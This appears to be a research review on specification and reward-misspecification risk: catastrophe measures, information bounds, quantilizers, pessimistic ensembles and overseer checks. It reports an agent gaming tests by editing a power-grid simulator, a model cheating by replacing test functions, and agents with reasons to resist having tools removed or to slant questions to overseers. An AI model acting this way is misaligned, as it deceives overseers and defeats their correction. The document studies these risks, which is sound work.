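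*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two other reference points. Baseline value is the value if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, those events come from the probability distribution with the shortest computer program, among distributions independent of human preferences. In Minecraft, 12 symbols of Python, not counting those that every such program needs, are enough to fill the world with random blocks. A program that short almost certainly couldn't describe a park or a town hall, so the resulting world would no longer contain the city.

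The degree of catastrophe is the share of the drop between these two points that the agent causes:

degree = (baseline value − agent's value) / (baseline value − orthogonal value)

A robot that knocks over a vase has done harm, because its owner would have been better off without the robot, but the degree of harm is close to zero. The degree is 1 for an agent that undoes everything people have built and would have gone on to build.

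The worst possible result is also a poor reference point. The player in the example is afraid of spiders, so the worst city is one where every building looks like a giant spider. Only a malicious agent would probably build it, whereas the usual worry is about agents that do harm while pursuing something else. If the spider city is worth −1,000 and random blocks are worth 0, the measures compare as follows.

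| Agent | Value | Loss as a share of the range from best to worst | Degree of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 100 | 45% | 0 |
| Breaks a vase | 99 | 45% | 0.01 |
| Flattens the city | 0 | 50% | 1 |

The definition applies to expected performance, averaged over everything the designers are unsure of, so a good average can hide a small chance of ruin. Suppose 99 in 100 agents built by some method are worth 300 each, and the other destroys the city and is worth 0. The average is 297, well above the baseline of 100, so the method doesn't count as catastrophic to any degree. Anyone worried about the one bad agent has to consider its probability separately.

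### Why competence is the danger

The same three researchers also proved a theorem about agents that score outcomes, where an outcome is everything the agent would observe after deployment. Their agent knows how each possible plan would turn out and picks the one with the highest expected score. The researchers conclude that such an agent becomes catastrophic because it is good at achieving its objective, and that a clumsy agent with the same objective would be safe.

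For example, suppose Arthur takes four steps and has ten actions to choose from at each, which makes 10,000 possible plans. Of these, 9,901 change nothing important and end in the same harmless outcome, while each of the other 99 ends in a different disaster. If Arthur picks a plan at random, Hugh is safe 99% of the time. If Arthur instead gives each of the 100 outcomes a score unrelated to Hugh's wishes and brings about the one that scores highest, Hugh is safe 1% of the time.

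The harmless outcome is easy to reach by accident, which protects Hugh from an incompetent agent, but not from one that knows how to reach the other 99 outcomes. People have already arranged the world to suit themselves, and most random behaviour leaves that arrangement intact. Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent choosing random actions in Minecraft would hardly affect the city, but they accept that random actions could be ruinous in other environments.

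For a more realistic case, the researchers imagine a coding agent that works on power grid software and is penalised for outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests, which a less able agent would probably have failed. The next fault could then black out the grid.

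The researchers accept that engineers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but argue that a capable agent has too many other ways to go wrong for anyone to list in advance. They don't claim that any particular disaster is inevitable.

### How much the objective has to contain

The theorem puts a number on this difficulty. It gives the least information about human preferences that a learned objective must carry if a capable agent is to pursue it safely:

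information ≥ (1/p) × D(v, q), where D(v, q) = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

- v is the safety threshold, the lowest average performance that counts as safe, on a scale where the best outcome scores 1.
- q is the uninformed level, which depends on how well the agent would do if its objective contained no information about what people want. The general theorem uses the average reward plus half its standard deviation. If every outcome is either safe (1) or unsafe (0), q can simply be the share of outcomes that are safe.
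- p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and the agent has to reach a safe one at least half the time. With v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits. If the agent could attain any outcome it chose, the objective would need only those 2.3 bits. But if its probability of attaining any given outcome is at most one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits.

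The factor of a million arises because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. In the simplest version of the proof, outcomes are randomly divided into a million groups, only one of which is attainable, and the agent takes the highest-scoring outcome in that group. Since the designers don't know which group it will be, their objective must give a safe outcome the highest score in about half of the groups. Each group requires 2.3 bits on average, and information about one group doesn't help with another, so the 2.3 bits are multiplied by a million.

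The 2.3 million bits take up about 0.3 megabytes, far less than a large neural network does, but most of what a network stores isn't information about human preferences. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so if comparisons were the only source, people would have to make at least 2.3 million of them. Ordinary text also contains information about what people want, but nobody knows how much of it a predictor absorbs.

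The researchers think the true requirement is vastly larger. An outcome might take terabytes to specify, because it includes every prompt, log and piece of data the agent would ever see. The contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are the researchers' interpretation of the formula, and they haven't measured either quantity for a real system.

### Limited optimisation

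The same paper contains a more hopeful result, that even a very poor objective can be useful to an agent that doesn't optimise it too hard. The researchers call this Goldilocks' law.

The agent starts from the policies that look best to someone who knows neither the details of the environment nor what people want. Optimisation then shifts probability towards the higher-scoring ones, weighting each by exp(score/λ), as in Gans's model. If some of the starting policies are better than others, then however few bits about human preferences the designers can supply, some objective within that limit, with a suitable λ, makes the agent do better than it would without the objective.

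The proof adds a small multiple k of the true reward to random noise. As optimisation begins, true performance rises at a rate of k times the variance in true value among the starting policies. For example, if half of those policies are worth 0.9 and half 0.7, the variance is 0.01. With k = 0.1, the rate is 0.001 per unit of 1/λ, so at λ = 10 the gain is about 0.0001.

The theorem guarantees only that the gain is above zero, and it doesn't specify where to stop optimising. It shows that a suitable objective exists, but not that any learned objective will do. The noise in the proof is independent of the true reward, but a learned predictor's errors might not be. If they favour bad policies strongly enough, performance could fall from the start.

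### How far the assumptions hold

The specification theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. People's preferences are much more regular than this. If Hugh dislikes losing his savings on Monday, he will dislike it on Tuesday too, and a predictor can learn both facts from one rating.

A second version of the theorem allows some generalisation. It sorts outcomes into known classes. All outcomes in a class have the same reward, and the classes are unconnected. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the probability of reaching some outcome in a class. The researchers argue that p would still be tiny. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that an agent that can attain one outcome in a class can attain all of them.

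That last step looks doubtful. Hugh doesn't care whether the landlord replies at 9.02 or 9.03, so both outcomes belong to the same class, but Arthur may be able to bring about only one of them. Arthur might be able to achieve a large class such as "Hugh's letters are answered and his money is safe" almost every time, even though each exact sequence of events within it is almost impossible to arrange. If p for that class were 0.9, the bound would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.6. The theorem would then no longer give a reason to expect catastrophe, although it wouldn't prove that 2.6 bits are enough, because it provides only a necessary condition.

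Much therefore depends on how well predictors generalise. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) suggests studying this by treating intended behaviour as a family of imperfect measures, or proxies, each with its own data and limit on acceptable error. Researchers train a system on some proxies and test it on others it has never seen. For Arthur, that could mean training on ratings of letters and repairs, then testing on ratings of bank transfers, which would be a much harder test than holding back a few more letters.

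The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of which outcomes are attainable. Marklund and colleagues note, in another context, that people evolved to need oxygen on a planet that has it. If attainable outcomes tend to suit people for such reasons, an agent with a poor objective might do better than the theorem implies.

The designers also fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment. The researchers expect that the burden would be lighter if people could keep updating the objective. In the million-group example, Arthur could find out which group was attainable and then ask Hugh about that group alone. The answer would need only about 2.3 bits, because Hugh could ignore the other 999,999 groups. The danger is that a capable agent might influence the answer.

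Finally, the agent must know its environment and optimise almost perfectly. No existing agent does, and current AI models often don't behave as though they had one fixed goal. The researchers say that a model whose parameters stay fixed after training isn't explicitly optimising an objective over outcomes, but they leave open whether it might act as if it were.

Other models of the problem don't assume that rewards are independent, but they give weaker conclusions. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether an agent can pass a strict test of its values and still be catastrophic. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People give the four possible settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. The agent agrees about the first three but gives the collision 1, so it will choose the collision.

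With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and disagreement about one of them is still enough to make an agent catastrophic. To rule out every catastrophic agent, a test would have to allow no errors, unless people regard some of the settings as perfect. Cross and colleagues proved that in a continuous world, even a test that allows only rare disagreements can't rule out every catastrophic agent, because the agent's values could always include a very narrow spike centred on the worst state.

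These results show that such agents are possible, but not that training would produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the agent with the narrow spike as not particularly natural. To estimate the probability of getting such an agent, they would need to know which value functions training tends to produce. They also use "catastrophic" for the worst state in the model, which is a stricter standard than orthogonal value.

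An agent can value everything that people value and still give those things the wrong weights. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may serve as many as possible and abandon quality completely. An optimising agent of this kind will still improve one thing whenever it can do so without making another worse. Whether the result is a disaster depends on how bad the worst trade-off between them is.

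### From outcomes to approval

None of these theorems is about an agent that chooses actions by how an overseer would rate them. In the power-grid example, an objective that counts outages favours loosening the safety thresholds, because that reduces the count. But an engineer asked to approve the change could reject it without working out what would happen next. Even a crude predictor might learn that people object to such changes.

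If we apply the specification theorem to single actions anyway, it gives at most a weak lower bound. Arthur can take any action on its list, so p is 1 and there is no factor of a million. If most of those actions are harmless, an uninformed choice already meets the safety threshold and the theorem gives no bound. This is an inference from the formula, and it covers only one list of actions. A predictor still has to work in every situation Arthur might enter, and a weak lower bound doesn't show that a poor predictor is safe.

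The inference fails if approval is really a forecast of outcomes. Suppose the predictor has learned a faulty objective over outcomes and rates each action by the highest score on that objective that a perfect planner could achieve after taking it. An agent that takes the top-rated action at every step then does exactly what the perfect planner would do, as in MONA with perfect forecasts. The theorem therefore applies in full, provided its other assumptions hold. The MONA experiments showed a practical version of this problem when approval depended on results.

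Christiano's advice that Hugh should rate actions by their consequences therefore carries some risk. But when Hugh asks how useful an action would be, he can imagine finishing the job himself instead of leaving it to a perfect planner. The forecast then assumes limited ability, so disasters that only a very capable agent could bring about shouldn't raise the rating. He can also mark down an action because he dislikes the method, whatever result he expects. Nobody has proved that either habit is enough to prevent catastrophe.

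Ratings based on consequences cause another problem when an agent adds them up, because people often reward things that are only useful for getting something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) presents a simple environment in which even slightly confusing means with ends leads to severe misalignment.

Suppose Hugh wants Arthur to repair his boiler. The predictor gives the repair a rating of 1, after which the job ends. It also gives Arthur 0.02 for each step spent holding the right tools. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding the tools forever is worth 0.02/0.01 = 2, more than the repair, so a reward-maximising Arthur never repairs the boiler. An approval-directed Arthur compares 1 with 0.02 and repairs it immediately. The reward-maximising Arthur is useless to Hugh, and if it is capable enough, it also has a reason to stop anyone, including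 Hugh, from taking the tools away.

### One untrained predictor, three agents

The difference between agents is sharpest when the predictor has learned nothing, for example if its ratings of the 10,000 plans are random numbers.

| Agent | How it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Tries to follow the ratings but acts more or less at random | About 1% |
| Capable, one step at a time | Takes the top-rated action at each of four steps | About 1% |
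| Capable planner | Finds the top-rated outcome and brings it about | 99% |

The one-step agent always picks the highest-rated action, but when the ratings are nonsense they have no connection with where its actions lead, so following them doesn't help it reach any particular outcome. The planner has a separate model of the environment, which works just as well when the ratings are bad. As the predictor gets worse, the planner stays good at reaching outcomes but gets worse at choosing which ones to pursue, while the one-step agent gets worse at both.

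The 99% figure depends on how the example counts outcomes. A planner with random ratings might find a high-scoring outcome that doesn't affect Hugh's life. In their paper on definitions, Marklund and colleagues write that their reference point was once the value achieved by a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal. They dropped it because it isn't obvious what such an agent would do.

The one-step agent's 1% risk isn't reassuring either, because it adds up over many rounds. An untrained neural network's ratings may also be less random than those in the example. The network could give the same action the top rating in almost every situation, and in Minecraft an agent that always preferred to break the block in front of it could do more damage than one that kept switching between actions.

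Real predictors usually have some training, and partial training can be more dangerous than none. Suppose engineers build Arthur's predictor from a model already trained to predict how the world works, then train it to predict approval from a few hundred ratings. It may forecast the results of each action very accurately but be badly wrong about which results Hugh would want. The top-rated action could then be an effective first step towards an outcome Hugh would hate. In that case, the predictor gives the one-step agent the competence of a planner, so choosing one step at a time protects Hugh much less.

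## Which design choices limit the damage from a bad predictor?

Myopic training gives Arthur no reason to steer towards situations that the predictor overrates, and decoupled approval removes some of the incentive to inflate ratings. Neither stops Arthur from taking a single action that the predictor badly overrates. Engineers can lower that risk by changing how Arthur uses the predictions, by keeping its actions close to behaviour they trust, or by having it consult Hugh.

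### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent designed not to always take the top-rated action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. The quantilizer needs a base policy, which could be a model of how people usually act in the same situation. It ranks the base policy's actions by score and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction, q. With q = 0.01, Arthur could draw 10,000 actions from the base policy, rank them by predicted approval and choose one of the top 100 at random.

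A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of actions is at most 100 times as likely as the base policy to take any given action, so its expected harm is at most 100 times as high. If it chooses from the top fraction q, the limit is 1/q times. If the base policy does something ruinous once in a million decisions, the 1% quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand. This holds for any predictor, even one that ranks every ruinous action at the top.

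In the earlier choice among a million actions, the predictor's average error was only 0.001, but its top-rated action would ruin Hugh. Suppose the base policy picks uniformly at random, and considered approval for the other actions is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| How Arthur chooses | Expected A |
|---|---|
| Takes the top-rated action | −1000 |
| Picks any action at random | 0.50 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 0.89 |

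The quantilizer has the best average, although it still ruins Hugh once in 10,000 decisions.

Choosing at random from the top-ranked actions also limits how good Arthur's choices can be. With a perfect predictor and normally distributed approval, choosing from the top 1% gives an average approval 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.85 for the best of 10,000. Choosing from a smaller top fraction q raises the average but weakens the guarantee. Taking the best of 100 candidates has a similar guarantee, since no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the policy that generates the candidates. This holds only if people trust that policy, which rules out a generator already trained on predicted approval.

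Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. Suppose the predictor overrates the base policy's actions by at most k on average and never underrates any action. The quantilizer's average A is then at least its average Â minus k/q. With k = 0.02, q = 0.1 and an average prediction of 0.9, the average A is at least 0.7. If the predictor can also underrate actions by up to 0.05, the guarantee drops to 0.25, because underestimates of ordinary actions can offset larger overestimates of the top-rated ones in the average error. Measuring the average absolute error instead would avoid this problem.

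Under Carey's assumptions, only imitating the base policy has a guarantee if there is no limit on how far the predictor can underrate or overrate actions. If overrating is limited but underrating isn't, either imitating or maximising gives the best guarantee. Quantilizing is best when the predictor can overrate actions by a lot but can't underrate them by much.

Carey's experiments were less encouraging. He gave agents misleading scores in three simulated games. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, but its real task was to keep moving forward without falling. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than maximisers at the real task in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where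 the theory gave a guarantee. His quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the ideal version.

The risk adds up over many decisions. At one in ten thousand per decision, Arthur has about a 10% chance of causing a disaster within a thousand decisions, compared with 0.1% for the base policy. The increase in risk can be much larger when a disaster takes several linked steps. Suppose a theft takes five steps and the base policy takes each with a probability of 1%, so it completes the theft once in 10 billion attempts. If the predictor rates each of these steps above every alternative, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all five every time. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

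Arthur could instead choose at random from the best 1% of complete plans that the base policy might follow. The theft would then be at most 100 times as likely as under the base policy, or one in 100 million. But the factor of 100 applies to the whole plan, so on a long job Arthur could improve on the base policy only slightly at each step. Ranking plans by their total predicted approval would also make Arthur a restrained reward-maximising agent. Quantilizing single actions fits approval-direction better but gives a weaker guarantee over a long job.

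An unsafe base policy can make the guarantee worthless. If the base policy causes a disaster once in 100 decisions, q = 0.01 allows a disaster in every decision. A learned model of human behaviour can also be wrong about rare actions. If it gives a ruinous action a probability of one in 10,000 when people would take it once in a million decisions, the limit on the action's probability at the same q rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. A contributor to the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought told a reader that how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem.

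### Ensembles and pessimism

A pessimistic agent ranks actions by a low estimate of approval instead of a best guess. Engineers can get this estimate from an ensemble, a group of predictors trained separately. Suppose five predictors rate a plain reply between 0.7 and 0.8, with an average of 0.76. They rate an unusual reply 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.99 and 0.2, with an average of 0.82. An agent that uses the average sends the unusual reply, while one that uses the lowest rating sends the plain one.

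Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a large gold model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained five predictors on the same labels and tried two pessimistic scores, the lowest of the five ratings and their average minus a penalty for disagreement. In some experiments they made 25% of the labels wrong.

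Picking the best of up to 12,500 answers by either score caused no overoptimisation. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single predictor when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when some labels were wrong. Using the plain average did cause overoptimisation when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. A single predictor required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

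Because a gold model supplied the labels, the predictors could not all learn the same human bias. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human-annotated data and found more problems. They trained a language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, then made five predictors from each copy. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data. But when two predictors from different copies each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Predictors from the same copy tended to overrate the same answers.

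Ensembles of predictors built from separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles built from one pretrained model, and both beat single predictors. But pretraining several models is expensive, and even then the predictors shared some errors. Among the models trained against these ensembles, those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers.

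Taking the lowest rating can also go wrong when predictors learn from comparisons, because comparisons don't determine a predictor's average rating. The lowest rating may then come from a predictor that rates everything lower than the others do. Eisenstein and colleagues changed the training to keep the averages near zero.

Ensembles are most useful against random noise and gaps in the data, where separate predictors are likely to make different mistakes. They can't correct a bias in the ratings, so five predictors trained on Hugh's evening ratings would probably all predict that he would approve of the lease with the boiler clause. Pessimism also makes Arthur pass up good actions because they are unfamiliar. Pessimism can help a reward-maximising agent too. In the five-step camera example, that agent would stop covering the camera only if the pessimistic estimate cut the later ratings from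 3 to below 1.375.

Pessimism doesn't always require an ensemble. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, developed a method that limits how much probability can shift to answers the base policy rarely gives. The method works as follows:

- Draw a number of answers from the base policy and score them.
- Use the scores and a caution setting, β, to calculate a threshold.
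- Go through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, and return the first one accepted.

Under Huang and colleagues' method, an answer's final probability rises linearly with its score above the threshold, rather than exponentially as it does under a KL penalty. In Gans's example, the rare bad output scored slightly higher than the good one. With the penalty setting β at 0.005, training with a KL penalty produces the bad output 69% of the time, and average quality is 0.55. At the same setting, Huang and colleagues' method would ideally produce it 12% of the time, with an average quality of 0.84. A KL penalty about three times as large would give the same result, so the method's advantage in this example is that a poorly chosen setting does less damage.

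Huang and colleagues proved that the pessimistic method's worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible if β suits the predictor's error and how often the base policy gives good answers. That loss shrinks in proportion to ε, the predictor's root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers. With best-of-n sampling, the worst-case loss may shrink only in proportion to ε to the power of two-thirds, even with the best choice of n. Cutting the error a thousandfold would then cut the loss only a hundredfold. Best-of-n also gets worse if it draws too many answers, while the pessimistic method has a guaranteed minimum performance however many it draws.

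In experiments with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 answers to each school mathematics problem. With the weakest predictor, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unaided model, while the pessimistic method roughly preserved it. With the strongest predictor, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many differences across the three tasks weren't statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because the researchers used the best β but didn't adjust n. Engineers who don't know the true quality of the answers couldn't choose β this way.

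### Limits on where an agent goes

Matching the KL budget to the amount of data can reduce overoptimisation, but a KL limit can still fail when scores are heavy-tailed. *Correlated Proxies* recommends using the chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead. It is calculated by dividing each outcome's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, averaging these ratios over what the new policy does, and subtracting 1. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the same ratios. An outcome that becomes a thousand times as likely therefore counts as 1,000 in the χ² average and about 6.9 in the KL average.

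In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising the probability of an extreme score from one in a quintillion to one in 100,000 added only about 0.0003 to the KL divergence, but it would add about 100 million to the χ² divergence. A χ² limit caps the possible gain in average score if the scores have a finite variance.

The paper applies this measure to how often an agent visits each situation and takes each action there. In a simulated diabetes task, the faulty reward penalised the cost of insulin, so a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy. Its actions at each step looked similar to the base policy's, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

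If r is the correlation between predicted and considered approval under the base policy, and χ² measures the change in visits, the theorem is

gain in A ≥ (1/r) × [gain in Â − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Each gain is the change in average approval per step, with later steps counting less, measured in standard deviations under the base policy. If r = 0.9, predicted approval rises by 1 and χ² is 2, then considered approval must rise by at least 0.43. If further training raises the predicted gain to 1.5 and χ² to 16, the lower limit falls to −0.27, and the theorem no longer rules out a decline.

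Engineers could stop while the lower limit is positive, but they would have to know r. A test on held-back ratings could overstate r if the raters share a bias. The paper also proves that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can provide a comparable guarantee.

The researchers trained agents on faulty rewards in five environments. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
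|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

These figures are medians over five runs, using the penalty setting that gave the best true reward. Engineers couldn't choose the setting this way without knowing the true reward, although χ² penalties also tended to work over a wider range of settings. In the pandemic task, keeping the agent near the base policy prevented a collapse, but the agent still did far worse than one trained on the true reward.

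For a language model that writes one answer, limiting visits is the same as limiting action probabilities, but the difference matters for an agent that acts over many steps. The method suits reward-maximising agents better than approval-directed ones, because the researchers subtract a penalty for unfamiliar visits from the reward and train the agent to maximise the total. Training an approval-directed Arthur this way would teach it to plan around later penalties, which would undo the benefit of myopic training. Hugh could instead give lower ratings to actions that lead somewhere unfamiliar, but the limit would then depend on the predictor again.

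### Asking the overseer and updating the predictor

If Arthur asks before acting, Hugh can sometimes correct an error in time. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 90% chance that Hugh would rate paying an invoice at 1 and a 10% chance that he would rate it at −5. Paying has an expected rating of 0.4, while leaving the invoice alone is certain to get 0.3. If Arthur doesn't ask, it pays. If it asks first, it can leave the invoice alone when Hugh objects, and the expected rating rises to 0.93. Asking is worthwhile if the interruption lowers Hugh's rating by less than 0.53.

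Now suppose the predictor wrongly puts the chance of an objection at 0.1% instead of 10%. Asking then appears to be worth only about 0.005, although its true value is still 0.53. If the penalty for an interruption is 0.01, Arthur pays without asking. The rule fails here because Arthur uses the predictor's own estimate to decide whether its prediction needs checking.

An ensemble of predictors might reveal some of this false confidence, but Eisenstein and colleagues found bad answers that every member rated highly. If Arthur asked Hugh only when the predictors disagreed, it wouldn't ask about those answers. Random checks on confident decisions would catch some of them, but checking 1% of decisions would miss a one-off disaster 99% of the time. Hugh could also require Arthur to ask before certain kinds of action, such as large payments, however confident the predictor is.

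If Arthur makes 1,000 decisions a day and asks Hugh about 2% of them, Hugh has to answer 20 questions, which takes an hour at three minutes each. If Arthur asks more often, Hugh might answer less carefully, and a hasty answer about the lease would repeat the original mistake. Asking therefore helps only if Hugh can recognise the problem in the time he has, and if Arthur waits for his answer before doing anything irreversible.

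An approval-directed agent can treat asking the human a question as one more action for the predictor to rate, and the human can approve of asking when the stakes are high. A reward-maximising agent may have a reason not to ask, because an honest answer could stop it from later collecting rewards that the predictor overestimates. It might also word its questions to get the answer that leads to the highest total reward.

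Updating the predictor while Arthur is in use mainly helps with decay and unfamiliar situations. Suppose the predictor has 300 old ratings averaging 0.9 for meetings at seven in the morning, but Hugh now rates them 0.1. If the predictor gives all ratings equal weight, it needs 300 new ones to bring its estimate down to 0.5. If ratings instead lose half their weight each month, about 38 new ones are enough once the old ones are three months old. But this also weakens rare warnings. A year-old rating against mixing two cleaning products would have about 1/4,000 of the weight of a new one.

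Updates can't undo permanent damage from the first mistake, and they can also leave some errors in place. If Hugh rates only what Arthur does, he can correct the predictor's overestimates after Arthur acts on them, but Arthur may never try the actions that the predictor underrates. Pessimism makes this worse by steering Arthur away from unfamiliar actions. Asking Hugh about actions that Arthur hasn't taken helps with both kinds of error, and decoupled approval keeps some kinds of tampering from distorting his answers.

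Hugh's corrections will sometimes be wrong, and *Steering RL Training* gives some idea of how much this matters. In its experiments, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, solved programming problems and could cheat by replacing the function that tested its answers. Without a safeguard, it learned to cheat in every run and cheated on 79% of the evaluation problems. The researchers then used detectors to flag cheating during training, and either penalised the flagged answers or left them out.

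With a perfect detector, penalties cut cheating to about 0%, and leaving out flagged answers cut it to 0.9%. When the researchers changed some of the detector's labels to make it 90% accurate, cheating under penalties averaged 15%, because one of three runs learned to cheat. But overall accuracy didn't determine how well a detector worked. A classifier that read the model's internal activations was only 80% accurate during training, yet penalties based on it cut cheating to 0%. Penalties based on less accurate detectors also reduced the model's programming ability more than leaving answers out did. In some cases the model learned to exploit flaws in the detectors, so a second learned check can have the same weakness as the predictor it is meant to correct.
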